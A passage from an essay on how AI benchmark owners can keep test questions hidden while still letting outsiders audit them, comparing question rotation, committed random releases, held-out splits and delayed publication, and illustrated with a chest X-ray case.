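| Cost of writing them | $225,000 | $45,000 |
| Questions public after the first round | 500 | 100 |
| Rounds until all the original questions are public | 1 | 5 |
| Questions shared with the previous round | 0 | 400 |

Rotation is much cheaper, and the questions shared between rounds make it easier to tell whether a new model is better or the new questions are easier. Rotation also suits law, where some answers go out of date every year. But a question that stays in use for five rounds goes to each developer's servers up to five times unless the owner uses an enclave. And if the rounds are six months apart, outsiders may wait two and a half years to discover an error in the answer key that has affected every ranking since the first.

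The owner could also retire and release only the best questions and keep the doubtful ones hidden. PeerBench would guard against this by having the people who write and check the questions commit to them in advance, and by later revealing a random selection. If 5% of the questions were faulty, outsiders who checked 100 random questions from the first round would have a 99% chance of finding at least one fault, as the earlier table shows. The release would serve as both a sampling audit and a stock of free test questions.

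Under NeurIPS's rule on held-out sets, most of the benchmark is public from the start, and the hidden part may never be released. Outsiders can inspect the public part thoroughly, but they need some assurance that the hidden part resembles it. Otherwise, a lower score on the hidden questions might only mean that they are harder. A random split, like the one the Stanford researchers made with their legal questions, makes such a difference in difficulty less likely. An owner could use the same commitments to prove that it chose the split before seeing the scores.

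### Questions that nobody planned to ask

According to Truong and colleagues, people who favour full openness would deal with contamination by continually adding new public questions. HELM, which publishes nearly all its prompts and results, comes close to full openness. Supporters of openness can object that none of the methods above lets an outsider investigate a new question about the data while it is hidden.

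The chest X-rays are a good test of this objection. The radiologist discovered the problem with chest drains by looking through the images that the model had got wrong. Someone auditing a random sample would have seen 50 X-rays but not the model's mistakes. A program run on the whole hidden set could have compared patients with and without drains only if someone had already recorded which patients had drains, and nobody had. In an enclave, the developer and the evaluator must both approve any new analysis, so a third person with a new idea would need permission from both.

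The owner of a private dataset could invite a radiologist to look at the images, and a careful one might find the same problem sooner than the public did. But the owner has to choose the right person and be willing to hear bad news, whereas any radiologist who suspects a problem can check public data themselves.

Delayed release meets much of the objection, because outsiders can eventually investigate whatever they like. But under the sample rules in *LLM Olympiad*, the organisers would release only aggregate logs, not each answer, for commercial models that run on the developer's servers. An outsider who wanted to know which tenants a chatbot had failed would have to pay to run the questions again, possibly on a newer version of the chatbot. Once the questions are public, the organisers no longer have to withhold the answers to keep the questions secret, so they could publish both together,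 except where the answers themselves are dangerous.
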